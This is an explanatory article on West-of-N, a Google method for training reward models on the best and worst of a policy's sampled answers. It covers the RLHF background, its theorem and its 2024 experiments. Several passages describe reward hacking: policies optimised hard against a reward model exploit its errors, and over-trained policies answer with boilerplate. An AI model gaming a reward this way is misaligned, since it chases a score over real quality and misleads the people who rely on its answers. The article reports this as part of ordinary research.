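# West-of-N: training reward models on the best and worst of a language model's own answers

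## How reward models were trained before West-of-N

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because the training takes far more judgements than people could supply. West-of-N is a way of making extra training data for a reward model. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (*West-of-N*, 2024) developed it at Google by combining two familiar techniques, best-of-N sampling and self-training.

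### RLHF in three steps

Reward models are important because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used RLHF to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Their project is a convenient example, partly because later researchers kept reusing its data.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A language model that can only continue text is trained on examples written by people, in this case summaries that Reddit users added to their own posts. In the second step, people compare pairs of summaries, and a reward model learns to predict which one they pick. The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to write summaries that score higher.

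That last step needs a brake. The full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y|x)$ is the probability that the current policy writes $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for the fine-tuned model from step one. If the policy favours a summary that the fine-tuned model would rarely write, the logarithm grows and more is subtracted from the score. The constant $\beta$ scales this penalty.

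The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy close to the sort of text that the reward model saw in training, which matters more here. A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will learn to score high by exploiting them instead of giving better answers. This is called reward hacking. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavier optimization the labellers liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that over-trained policies at Anthropic answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

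The procedure works very well within its limits. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only with supervised learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### From choices to scores

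Labellers supply choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives it by giving each item a positive strength $p$, so that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

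The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is called the sigmoid, so the probability is the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores.

Suppose one summary scores 1.5 and another 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people prefer the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

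To train the model, take a preference pair (a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred), call the preferred answer $y_+$ and the other $y_-$, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction and 1.31 for the same gap in the wrong direction. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training on a pair pushes its two scores. The push is 0.5 for a pair that the model cannot yet tell apart, but only about 0.05 for a pair that it already separates correctly by 3 points, so the model learns little from easy pairs. If an easy pair like this is mislabeled, though, the push is 0.95 in the wrong direction.

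A reward model of this kind is pointwise, meaning it scores one answer at a time. In practice it is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. A pairwise model reads two answers together and returns the probability that the first is better. It can compare their details directly, and its preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. They may even be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. But a pairwise model can't score an answer on its own, and standard reinforcement learning needs such a score. So the model used to train the policy is normally pointwise, though a pairwise model can still be useful for labelling data.

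### The trouble with human labels

Stiennon and colleagues put a lot of work into their comparisons. They filtered about three million Reddit posts down to 123,169, keeping only those whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so that length would affect the judgements less. They hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Each labeller first wrote what the summaries seemed to mean without seeing the post, then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

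The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and labellers spent thousands of hours producing the training set. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs by only about 1.1%.

The labels were still noisy despite this care. On a shared set of comparisons, where random guessing would give 50% agreement, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, so careless labellers were probably not the main problem. It is often hard to decide which of two answers is better. Taking the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the cost, and the team usually paid for only one label per pair.

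An answer is on-policy if it comes from the policy that the reward model will train, and off-policy otherwise. The summaries in this dataset came from the current policy, earlier policies, various baselines and the Reddit users themselves, and the researchers say they had no systematic plan for the mix. A reward model trained on such pairs may score the policy's own answers inaccurately. Even data that start out on-policy become off-policy as training changes the policy. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call the resulting reward model "stale". They mention periodically training a new one on fresh samples, which takes time and, with human labellers, means paying for more labels.

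People are worst at labelling the pairs that would help most here. When two summaries came from the same RLHF policy, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, compared with about 80% when one came from a supervised model and the other from the Reddit user. Two samples from one good policy tend to be about equally good, which leaves little reason to prefer either.

### Labels from a language model

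Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) aims to reduce the cost of labelling by using a prompted language model in place of human labellers. The rest of RLHF is unchanged. In Bai and colleagues' version, the model to be trained writes two answers to a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. A second model, the feedback model, then gets a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the answer a wise and polite person would more likely give. The researchers wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each pair.

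They then used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two options as the label, for example 0.6 and 0.4. This worked much better than forcing each label to 0 or 1. The final training set mixed 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness.

Lee and colleagues tested machine labels directly against human ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They used Google's PaLM 2 as the labeller. As with other pairwise models, the order of the two answers affected its choice, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. In summarization, human judges preferred the RLAIF policy to the supervised baseline in 71% of comparisons and the RLHF policy to the same baseline in 73%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The two policies tied when compared directly. In harmless dialogue, 88% of the RLAIF policy's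 answers were harmless, against 76% of the RLHF policy's. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

They also tried combining the two kinds of label and saw no improvement over human labels alone. They suspected that a different set-up might do better, but the result was not encouraging for anyone hoping to add synthetic pairs to a human dataset.

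### Pairs with the answer built in

RLAIF does not solve the other difficulty, because a language model also struggles to compare two answers of similar quality. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a user wants help spreading an insult about someone, and both sampled replies go along with it. The labelling model still gives one of them a 58% chance of being better, and about 60% of the labels in that dataset were even closer to 50%. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns mostly noise.

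An alternative, reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), changes how the answers are generated. The same model answers twice, once with a prompt for a harmless response and once with a nearly identical prompt for a harmful one. RLCD labels the first answer as preferred without scoring either one. The two prompts should differ in as few words as possible, or the reward model may learn an irrelevant difference in style.

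Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLCD gives up examples near the classification boundary in exchange for more accurate labels. This tradeoff was worthwhile when a small model, LLaMA-7B, produced the data. Human raters, splitting nine points between two answers, gave RLCD 5.62 and RLAIF 3.38 for harmlessness. With the larger LLaMA-30B, the scores were 4.71 and 4.29, and the methods were level on helpfulness. The tradeoff is apparently much less necessary when the labeller is better.

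RLCD's answers are also off-policy, because they come from altered prompts that the policy never receives in ordinary use. Pace and colleagues rightly add that its labels are still noisy, since a model prompted to give a harmful answer does not always give one.

### Best-of-N sampling and self-training

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the top one is kept. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first is kept. A developer can do this for every user request or fine-tune the policy on the top answers. The second variant is called rejection sampling, and Lambert suggests using 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt for it. The results depend on the scorer. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner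 and at a much lower level than with their reward models. By the end of 2023 best-of-N was a common tool for training policies, but according to Pace and colleagues nobody had yet used it to train the reward model.

In self-training, a teacher model learns from a small labelled set and then labels a larger unlabelled one, and a student model learns from both. These model-generated labels are called pseudolabels. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that learned from its own output instead of from an external teacher, and showed that in practical cases it did almost as well as a taught one.

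Thirty years later Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to words with two meanings. For example, the word "plant" occurred 7,538 times in a body of text. Yarowsky labelled the occurrences near "life" as living plants and those near "manufacturing" as factories, which covered about 2% of the total. Yarowsky then trained a classifier on these and ran it on the rest, added to the training set only the cases where the classifier's probability passed a threshold, and repeated the process until nothing changed. Accuracy across the words tested was above 96%.

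Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) did the same on a much larger scale in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. Their teacher model labelled images from a collection of 300 million, and they dropped every image on which its confidence was 0.3 or lower. The student model was at least as large as the teacher and learned to reproduce the labels from distorted versions of the images. It reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier model of the same family.

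*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), explains the habit of keeping only confident pseudolabels. Classifiers make most of their mistakes near the decision boundary, so labels far from it are more likely to be right. And a student that accepts every label at once ends up as a copy of its teacher. But a high threshold relies heavily on the teacher's confidence, which a small labelled set can easily distort, and early mistakes can compound from round to round.

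Human labels seem to behave differently. Stiennon and colleagues found that including their labellers' low-confidence choices was better than leaving them out, though these choices were less useful than the confident ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because examples near the boundary are normally valuable if someone can label them correctly.

### Reward models since 2023

The Bradley-Terry loss still works well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight pointwise models with the plain version of it, and the best of them beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Datasets of a few tens of thousands of pairs labelled entirely by hand are now outdated. Liu and colleagues used 26 million pairs, about 400 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had, selected from a pool of 40 million. People verified a small core of the data. Language models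 labelled further pairs after being shown similar human-labelled examples, and the pipeline searched for pairs that resembled the reward model's past mistakes. At the largest scale, the pipeline borrowed from self-training and skipped relabelling for pairs on which the reward model was already confident. The answers came from more than 40 public sources, so they are off-policy for most policies.

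Other methods have also replaced reward models for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats verifiable rewards as a separate branch of the field, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, so there is no need to predict a preference. For tasks without a checkable answer, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a newer approach in which a language model grades answers against a written rubric. Lambert says in a lecture that prompted judges of this general kind still tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model tests, but they are cheaper to set up, and developers use them widely.

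## The January 2024 proposal: making pairs from the best and worst answers

Pace and colleagues posted their method on 22 January 2024 as a preprint titled *West-of-N: Synthetic Preference Generation for Improved Reward Modeling*. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Pace did the research during an internship at Google, and the other four worked at Google Research. They presented it as a poster at a workshop on data problems at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. On 25 October 2024 they released a revision, retitled *West-of-N: Synthetic Preferences for Self-Improving Reward Models*. The revision added a dataset and a second model family and corrected the statement of a theorem, but it did not change the algorithm.

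As Pace and colleagues acknowledge, other groups were picking pairs in the same way at about the same time, but used them to train policies directly with DPO.

### The procedure

The method needs a policy, a set of preference pairs and a second set of prompts with no labels at all. The preference pairs can come from people or from another model. The steps are:

1. Train a base preference model on the existing pairs. This model is the teacher.
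2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample N answers from the policy.
3. Find the two answers for which the teacher is most confident that one beats the other, and mark the winner as preferred.
4. If wanted, discard the less trustworthy of the new pairs.
5. Train a new reward model, the student, on the old and new pairs together.

In symbols, step 3 picks

$$(y_+, y_-) = \arg\max_{y_i,\, y_j} P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$$

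where $P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$ is the teacher's probability that answer $y_i$ is better than $y_j$ for the prompt $x$, and the search covers all pairs among the N samples. If the teacher gives each answer a score, this is simply the highest-scoring answer and the lowest-scoring one, because under the Bradley-Terry model a wider gap always means a higher probability.

Pace and colleagues normally sampled 64 answers per prompt. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes the policy choose its more likely words somewhat more often than usual. The student trained on equal numbers of old and new pairs.

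Step 3 departs from earlier self-training. Yarowsky worked with existing words, and Xie and colleagues with existing images, so they could only discard the examples on which the teacher had low confidence. A language model can write any number of answers to a prompt, so West-of-N can keep sampling until it has a pair that the teacher can rank with high confidence. Every prompt then yields a usable pair, even if two random answers to it would have been nearly tied.

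The answers are also on-policy. Once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, the procedure can run again, with the student as the new teacher and the updated policy generating the answers. This takes computing time but requires no new human labels.

### A teacher that compares and a student that scores

The teacher is pairwise for accuracy, which is possible because it only labels pairs. The student has to be pointwise for reinforcement learning. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model of each kind on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The pairwise model agreed with the human label on 73.23% of unseen pairs and the pointwise model on 71.34%. This difference is about twice the improvement Stiennon and colleagues got from doubling the human data.

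Pace and colleagues also used Zhao and colleagues' input format. The teacher reads a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". The student reads a post and one summary and outputs "good" or "bad", and the probability of "good" can serve as its score. Pace and colleagues introduce reward models using the Bradley-Terry training described in the previous section, but the student's training is a little different. The student sees each answer separately, labeled "good" if that answer won its comparison and "bad" if it lost. These labels are crude for close pairs, because a decent answer is labeled "bad" even if it lost narrowly. They fit the best and worst of 64 answers much better, which may be one reason why such pairs suit this student.

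### The tournament

Finding the best and worst answers with a pairwise teacher takes many comparisons. Checking every pair among 64 answers would take 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons for a single prompt. Pace and colleagues instead use an elimination tournament adapted from Zhao and colleagues.

The first round splits the 64 answers at random into 32 pairs, and the teacher picks the better answer in each. Further rounds pair up the 32 winners until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so this takes 31 comparisons. The 32 losers go through similar rounds in which the worse answer advances, which takes another 31. The total is 32 + 31 + 31 = 94 comparisons, or $3N/2 - 2$ for any $N$ that is a power of two.

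Zhao and colleagues had ranked eight summaries in a tournament and trained the policy itself on the pairs from all seven matches. Pace and colleagues keep only one pair per prompt, the overall winner and loser.

The result is approximate. One wrong judgment in an early round can eliminate the best answer, and if the teacher's preferences are cyclic, there may be no best answer. This probably does little harm, since the second- or third-best answer out of 64 should still be far better than the worst. A smaller problem is that the teacher has usually not compared the final two answers with each other, because they could only have been paired in the first round. A developer needs a 95th comparison to find out how confident the teacher is about the final pair.

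### Two filters

The first optional filter uses that confidence. The teacher assigns a probability to each new pair, and the developer ranks the pairs by it and keeps those above some cut-off, such as the top half. Pace and colleagues chose the cut-off by trying several and checking the results on validation data. This filter compares prompts with one another, whereas the tournament compares answers to the same prompt. Some prompts leave little room for a good or a bad answer, so even the best and worst of 64 replies can be hard to tell apart.

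The second filter removes answers that the policy would rarely write. Picking extremes tends to pick oddities, so a larger N makes the pair less typical of the policy, which partly undoes the benefit of on-policy data. For each pair, Pace and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the two answers,

$$\log \pi(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y_- \mid x)$$

and discard the pairs with the lowest totals. Because the filter uses the sum, a very likely answer can make up for a very unlikely partner. The formula also has no correction for length. Every extra word lowers the log-probability of an answer, so the filter should tend to keep pairs of short answers, an effect that Pace and colleagues do not discuss.

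Both filters improved the student further in the 2024 experiments.

### How it relates to self-training and RLAIF

If N is 2, there is only one possible pair, so West-of-N is plain self-training, in which the teacher chooses between two sampled answers and the student is trained on the result. An imperfect teacher gets many of these random pairs wrong, and the student learns the mistakes. Pace and colleagues present West-of-N as a way to fix this problem.

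The West-of-N paper also treats RLAIF as a special case of plain self-training, in which the labelled set is empty and the teacher is a prompted language model. This description is fair, but it stretches the usual meaning of self-training, because the teacher did not learn its preferences from a small labelled set.

A developer can use both methods, because RLAIF concerns who labels the pairs and West-of-N concerns which pairs to label. Pace and colleagues combined them by using RLAIF to label an ordinary set of pairs, training a base preference model on those pairs, and using this smaller model to run the tournaments. This takes less compute than having the prompted language model judge the whole tournament, which would require 94 calls to a large model per prompt. Their pipeline uses no human preference labels in its training data. They ran West-of-N on top of RLCD pairs in the same way.

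### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows why the extremes are easier to label and what else comes with choosing them. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from Pace and colleagues. Suppose every answer has a true quality, and the teacher's score is that quality plus an error. The quality and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) across answers.

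If the teacher labels two random answers, it is right 75% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' pairwise model. The best and worst of 64 answers have scores that are much further apart. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives a formula for the average distance between the largest and smallest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 64 draws, that distance is about 4.7. The teacher's scores have a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1, so the average gap between the top and bottom scores is about 6.6.

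Only part of this gap is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse the same kind of model and show that an answer with score $s$ has an expected true quality of

$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

when both averages are zero. The two variances are equal here, so half of the gap is quality and half is error, about 3.3 each.

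| Answers sampled | Pairs labelled correctly | Average gap in quality | Average gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | about 92% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | about 97% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 64 | over 99% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The teacher mislabels a quarter of random pairs but almost none of these best-and-worst pairs. Filtering random pairs by confidence could achieve this too, but only about one random pair in 1,100 has a score gap as large as 6.6. A developer would need about 2,200 answers to find one, compared with 64 for a best-and-worst pair.

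The last column shows the drawback of raising N. The labels become more accurate, but the error in the preferred answer's favour grows too, and the ratio of quality to error never improves. Whether this matters depends on the kind of error. If it is random and unrelated to the text, the student cannot predict it, and it averages out over many prompts. But if the teacher's only error is to overrate long answers, the preferred answers in the new pairs will exceed the rejected ones by as many standard deviations in length as in quality. The pairs then support rewarding length as much as rewarding quality, even though over 99% of the labels are correct. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether West-of-N has passed on a bias.

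A better teacher helps in both respects. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 instead of 1, the teacher labels 85% of random pairs correctly, and the best and worst of 64 answers differ by about 4.2 in quality but only 1.0 in error. The original human-labelled pairs stay in the training mixture and also dilute the bias, if the labellers do not share it.

The simple model overstates the benefit of large N because it implies that true quality always rises with the teacher's score. Gao and colleagues tested this by using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they selected answers more aggressively by a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. They concluded that real errors must violate the simple model's assumptions, or that some other kind of failure also occurs.

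The drawback of easy pairs is that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns little from a pair it already separates well, and the best and worst of 64 answers soon become such a pair. Such pairs also contain no information about how to rank two good answers. Pukdee and Balcan (2026) later studied this tradeoff formally in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*.

### The theorem and its limits

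Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem about label accuracy. Let $P^*(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)$ be the true probability that people prefer $y_+$ to $y_-$. If the teacher's estimate of this probability is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, for any prompt and any pair of answers, then as N grows without limit, the pair that West-of-N selects is correctly labelled with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. For example, if the teacher is always within 0.1 of the truth, that probability is at least 80%.

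The proof takes three lines. Call the selected answers $y_B$ and $y_W$, for best and worst, and let $y_+$ and $y_-$ be any other pair of answers to the same prompt. In the limit,

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y_B \succ y_W) &\ge P_\theta(y_B \succ y_W) - \varepsilon \\
&\ge P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \varepsilon \\
&\ge P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) - 2\varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the teacher is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The second holds because West-of-N chose the pair with the highest teacher probability, and the third applies the error bound again. The result holds for every pair $y_+, y_-$, including the one on which people agree most. Pace and colleagues take the true preference for that pair to be 1, which gives $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

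In the January version, Pace and colleagues left out the limit of infinite sample size, as if the best pair in a finite sample were the best of all possible pairs. The revision fixed this, but a guarantee about infinite samples is odd because nobody trains on one. A language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so an infinite sample would contain gibberish and every answer that the teacher happens to score wrongly.

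The final step also relies on an unstated assumption that every prompt has some pair on which people's preference is certain or nearly certain. If people split 90 to 10 on the clearest pair for a prompt, the guarantee drops from $1 - 2\varepsilon$ to $0.9 - 2\varepsilon$. The assumption is perhaps reasonable when the sample includes gibberish, but it might not hold for 64 competent summaries of a short post.

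The error bound is a much bigger problem. It has to hold for every pair, so the teacher's worst mistake determines it. Suppose true preferences are all certain, so $P^*$ is always 0 or 1. If the teacher gets even one pair wrong, it has given a probability below 0.5 to an outcome whose true probability is 1. Then $\varepsilon$ is larger than 0.5 and $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If the teacher gets no pairs wrong, the labels are all correct and the theorem is unnecessary.

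The illustration above is a case of this kind, because the better answer is always the one with the higher quality. The teacher mislabels a quarter of random pairs, so the theorem gives no guarantee, but West-of-N still labels over 99% of its pairs correctly. It works here because large errors are rare and large score gaps usually reflect real differences, two facts that the theorem doesn't use.

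The result does have some content when preferences are uncertain. A teacher that assigns a preference a probability of 0.45 when the true value is 0.6 has picked the wrong answer with an error of only 0.15, so a teacher can make mistakes on close pairs and still have a small $\varepsilon$. The first line of the proof is probably the most useful part, because it needs neither an infinite sample nor a certain preference. At any N, the label is correct with probability at least the teacher's confidence minus $\varepsilon$. If the teacher gives the selected pair 0.98 and is never off by more than 0.1, the label is right at least 88% of the time. This is also a decent argument for the confidence filter.

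But even this version needs a bound that covers the selected pair, and selection makes large errors more likely. A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly misjudge a few rare answers, and a larger sample is more likely to include one of them. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which the policy produces a misjudged answer with a probability of at least 3/N. The answer then appears among N samples more than 95% of the time, and the loss from best-of-N sampling grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times √N. West-of-N can pick a bad answer as its best because the teacher overrates it, and can also pick a good answer as its worst because the teacher underrates it.

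Pace and colleagues knew that a large N could lead to reward hacking of the teacher, though they saw no sign of it up to N = 64. In the January version, they suggested that future work could measure the teacher's uncertainty, for instance by training several teachers, and discard the pairs on which it was too high. They removed this suggestion from the October revision.

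## What the 2024 experiments found

Pace and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether West-of-N pairs could replace extra human labels. They trained one reward model on half of a human-labelled dataset, a second on all of it, and a third on half the human labels mixed in equal parts with West-of-N pairs. The prompts for the West-of-N pairs came from the unused half, so the second and third models were trained on the same prompts. For half of those prompts, however, the third model's training data used answers from the policy, with the winner chosen by the teacher.

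### Models, data and judges

Most of the experiments used T5-XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, as both policy and reward model. The two datasets were the Reddit collection, known as TL;DR, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contains about 170,000 pairs of chatbot replies. People judged roughly 70% of these pairs for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness.

The October revision added an experiment on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, using Gemma 2B, a much smaller model. This experiment started from GPT-4's ratings of the answers. Pace and colleagues report that West-of-N improved the reward model there too. Most of the exact figures below come from tables in the January version. The revision shows the main results as plots, and Pace's doctoral thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025), gives the same values.

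The researchers first tested how well each reward model predicted the human choice on unseen pairs. They then used it to pick the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned policy, and a judge compared that answer with a single ordinary one from the same policy. For TL;DR, but not for Helpful and Harmless, they also ran reinforcement learning against each reward model and compared the trained policy with the fine-tuned one.

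Both judges were language models. One was GPT-4, which saw a few worked examples and compared every pair in both orders. The other, which the researchers called the Autorater, was T5-Large, a smaller relative of the reward models. They trained it on the human comparisons they had set aside for testing. It agreed with human labels on 71.3% of other TL;DR pairs, 64.5% of Helpful pairs and 70.0% of Harmless pairs, so it was about as error-prone as the models it was judging.

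The Autorater was trained on different pairs than the reward models, but the labellers and the sources of the answers were the same, so it may share the reward models' biases, possibly including a preference for longer answers. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time if the edit had made it shorter. Their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Pace and colleagues did not adjust their win rates for length.

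### Compared with twice as many human labels

These are the main TL;DR results, in percent. The win rates are for the policy after reinforcement learning.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy | Win rate (Autorater) | Win rate (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| All the human labels | 71.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
| Half the human labels + West-of-N | 72.5 | 85.1 | 70.9 |

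West-of-N has the highest number in every column, but the margins are small and have no error bars. Each win rate comes from about 1,000 comparisons. At around 70%, that gives a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of up to 1.5 points, and about 2 points for the difference between two rates. The 0.3-point gap between West-of-N and all the human labels in the GPT-4 column is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and even the 1.7-point gap between West-of-N and half the labels could easily be chance. The January version also gives two values for the half-label model's best-of-64 win rate under the Autorater, 85.2% in one table and 86.1% in two others.

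Some of the evidence on TL;DR is stronger. The Autorater's best-of-64 win rate rose from 85.2% with half the labels to 90.4% with West-of-N, a gain of more than three standard errors. Pace and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the trained policies directly on 1,000 posts, which is better evidence than two separate win rates against a weaker opponent. The West-of-N policy beat the one trained with all the human labels.

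On the Anthropic data, GPT-4 slightly favoured the model with all the human labels. This table gives GPT-4's best-of-64 win rates for each dataset, including those for two other kinds of synthetic pairs.

| Reward model trained on | TL;DR | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 72.8 | 77.5 | 72.3 |
| Half + RLAIF | 74.3 | 80.5 | 67.2 |
| Half + RLCD | 72.1 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
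| Half + West-of-N | 75.0 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| All the human labels | 73.7 | 81.6 | 82.7 |

Autorater scores were also slightly higher with all the human labels on Helpful (74.2% to 73.8%), but higher with West-of-N on Harmless (73.3% to 72.5%). All these gaps are smaller than one standard error. In accuracy, West-of-N was 0.6 points ahead on Helpful and level on Harmless.

In January, Pace and colleagues described the effect as "comparable to or greater than" that of adding a similar amount of human data. "Comparable" is fair, but "greater" depends on TL;DR, where the second half of the human labels added only 0.7 points of accuracy and, after reinforcement learning, 1.4 points to the win rate as judged by GPT-4. Harmless is a harder test and gives the best result in the paper. There the second half of the human labels raised the win rate by 10.4 points, and West-of-N raised it by 9.5 points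 without them.

### How large is the gain in accuracy?

The revision reports an accuracy gain of up to 2.3% from West-of-N, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data, a figure taken from Stiennon and colleagues. The 2.3% matches the relative gain on TL;DR, where accuracy rose 1.6 percentage points, from 70.9% to 72.5%. Stiennon and colleagues do not specify their unit, but they were describing a plot of accuracy, so they probably meant percentage points. If so, the comparison mixes units and overstates West-of-N's advantage. The TL;DR experiment offers a cleaner comparison, and West-of-N still helped more there: the same kind of model gained 1.6 points from West-of-N and 0.7 points from twice the human labels.

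However, part of this advantage comes from the teacher. The pairwise teacher, trained on only half the labels, was 72.5% accurate on TL;DR, better than the pointwise model trained on all of them, and the student did no better than its teacher. The student was slightly worse than the teacher on Helpful, at 66.7% against 66.9%, and better on Harmless, at 72.3% against 71.4%. So on TL;DR, West-of-N mostly passed the accuracy of a pairwise model on to a pointwise one, which is useful because reinforcement learning needs the pointwise kind. But the model trained on all the human labels had no pairwise teacher, and it might have done better with one.

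Pace and colleagues explain the small benefit of extra human labels differently. The answers in the human datasets did not come from their policy, so more of these labels should mainly improve the reward model on answers the policy rarely generates.

### Compared with RLAIF and RLCD

West-of-N beat the other methods of making synthetic pairs on most measures. Pace and colleagues list RLAIF, one of those methods, as on-policy because a language model can label new answers from the policy. In their experiment, however, PaLM 2 Bison, a Google model, relabelled the answer pairs already in the human datasets, while West-of-N used new answers and a different labeller. If West-of-N does better than RLAIF, the reason could be the source of the answers, the labeller, the selection of the best and worst answers, or some mixture of these.

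New answers alone are probably not the reason. Plain self-training, which also uses new answers from the policy, reached an accuracy of 70.2% on TL;DR, compared with 71.1% for RLAIF with the old answers.

On Harmless, adding RLAIF pairs was worse than adding nothing. The win rate fell from 72.3% to 67.2% as judged by GPT-4, and from 70.1% to 60.8% as judged by the Autorater. Pace and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 was worse than people at recognising harmful content. But Lee and colleagues, who also used PaLM 2 labels, had found that RLAIF produced more harmless answers than human feedback did. The Harmless result is therefore weak evidence against RLAIF in general, and a better labelling prompt or fresh answers might have changed it.

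The two judges gave conflicting results for RLAIF on Helpful. Adding RLAIF pairs raised the win rate by 3 points under GPT-4, almost level with West-of-N, but lowered it from 73.4% to 68.7% under the Autorater. Pace and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 is biased in favour of RLAIF. They had chosen PaLM 2 as the labeller so that the same model would not both label and judge, but two large language models may well rate answers similarly.

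The RLCD pairs were also off-policy. For TL;DR, the researchers prompted PaLM 2 separately for two contrasting summaries, for example a "coherent" one and an "incoherent" one. For the Anthropic data, they reused Yang and colleagues' published pairs. Adding RLCD lowered accuracy on TL;DR from 70.9% to 68.8%. On Harmless, its accuracy was 72.1%, almost the same as West-of-N's 72.3%, but its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 8.5 points lower.

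So two reward models can predict human choices on old pairs equally well and still pick very different answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes the same general point in a review of later research. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes an example. Among eight strong reward models in its on-policy group, the one with the lowest benchmark score (55.5, against 68.5 for the highest) produced the best policy after reinforcement learning. The eight policies were only 1.2 points apart, so the differences in benchmark score hardly affected how well the policies performed.

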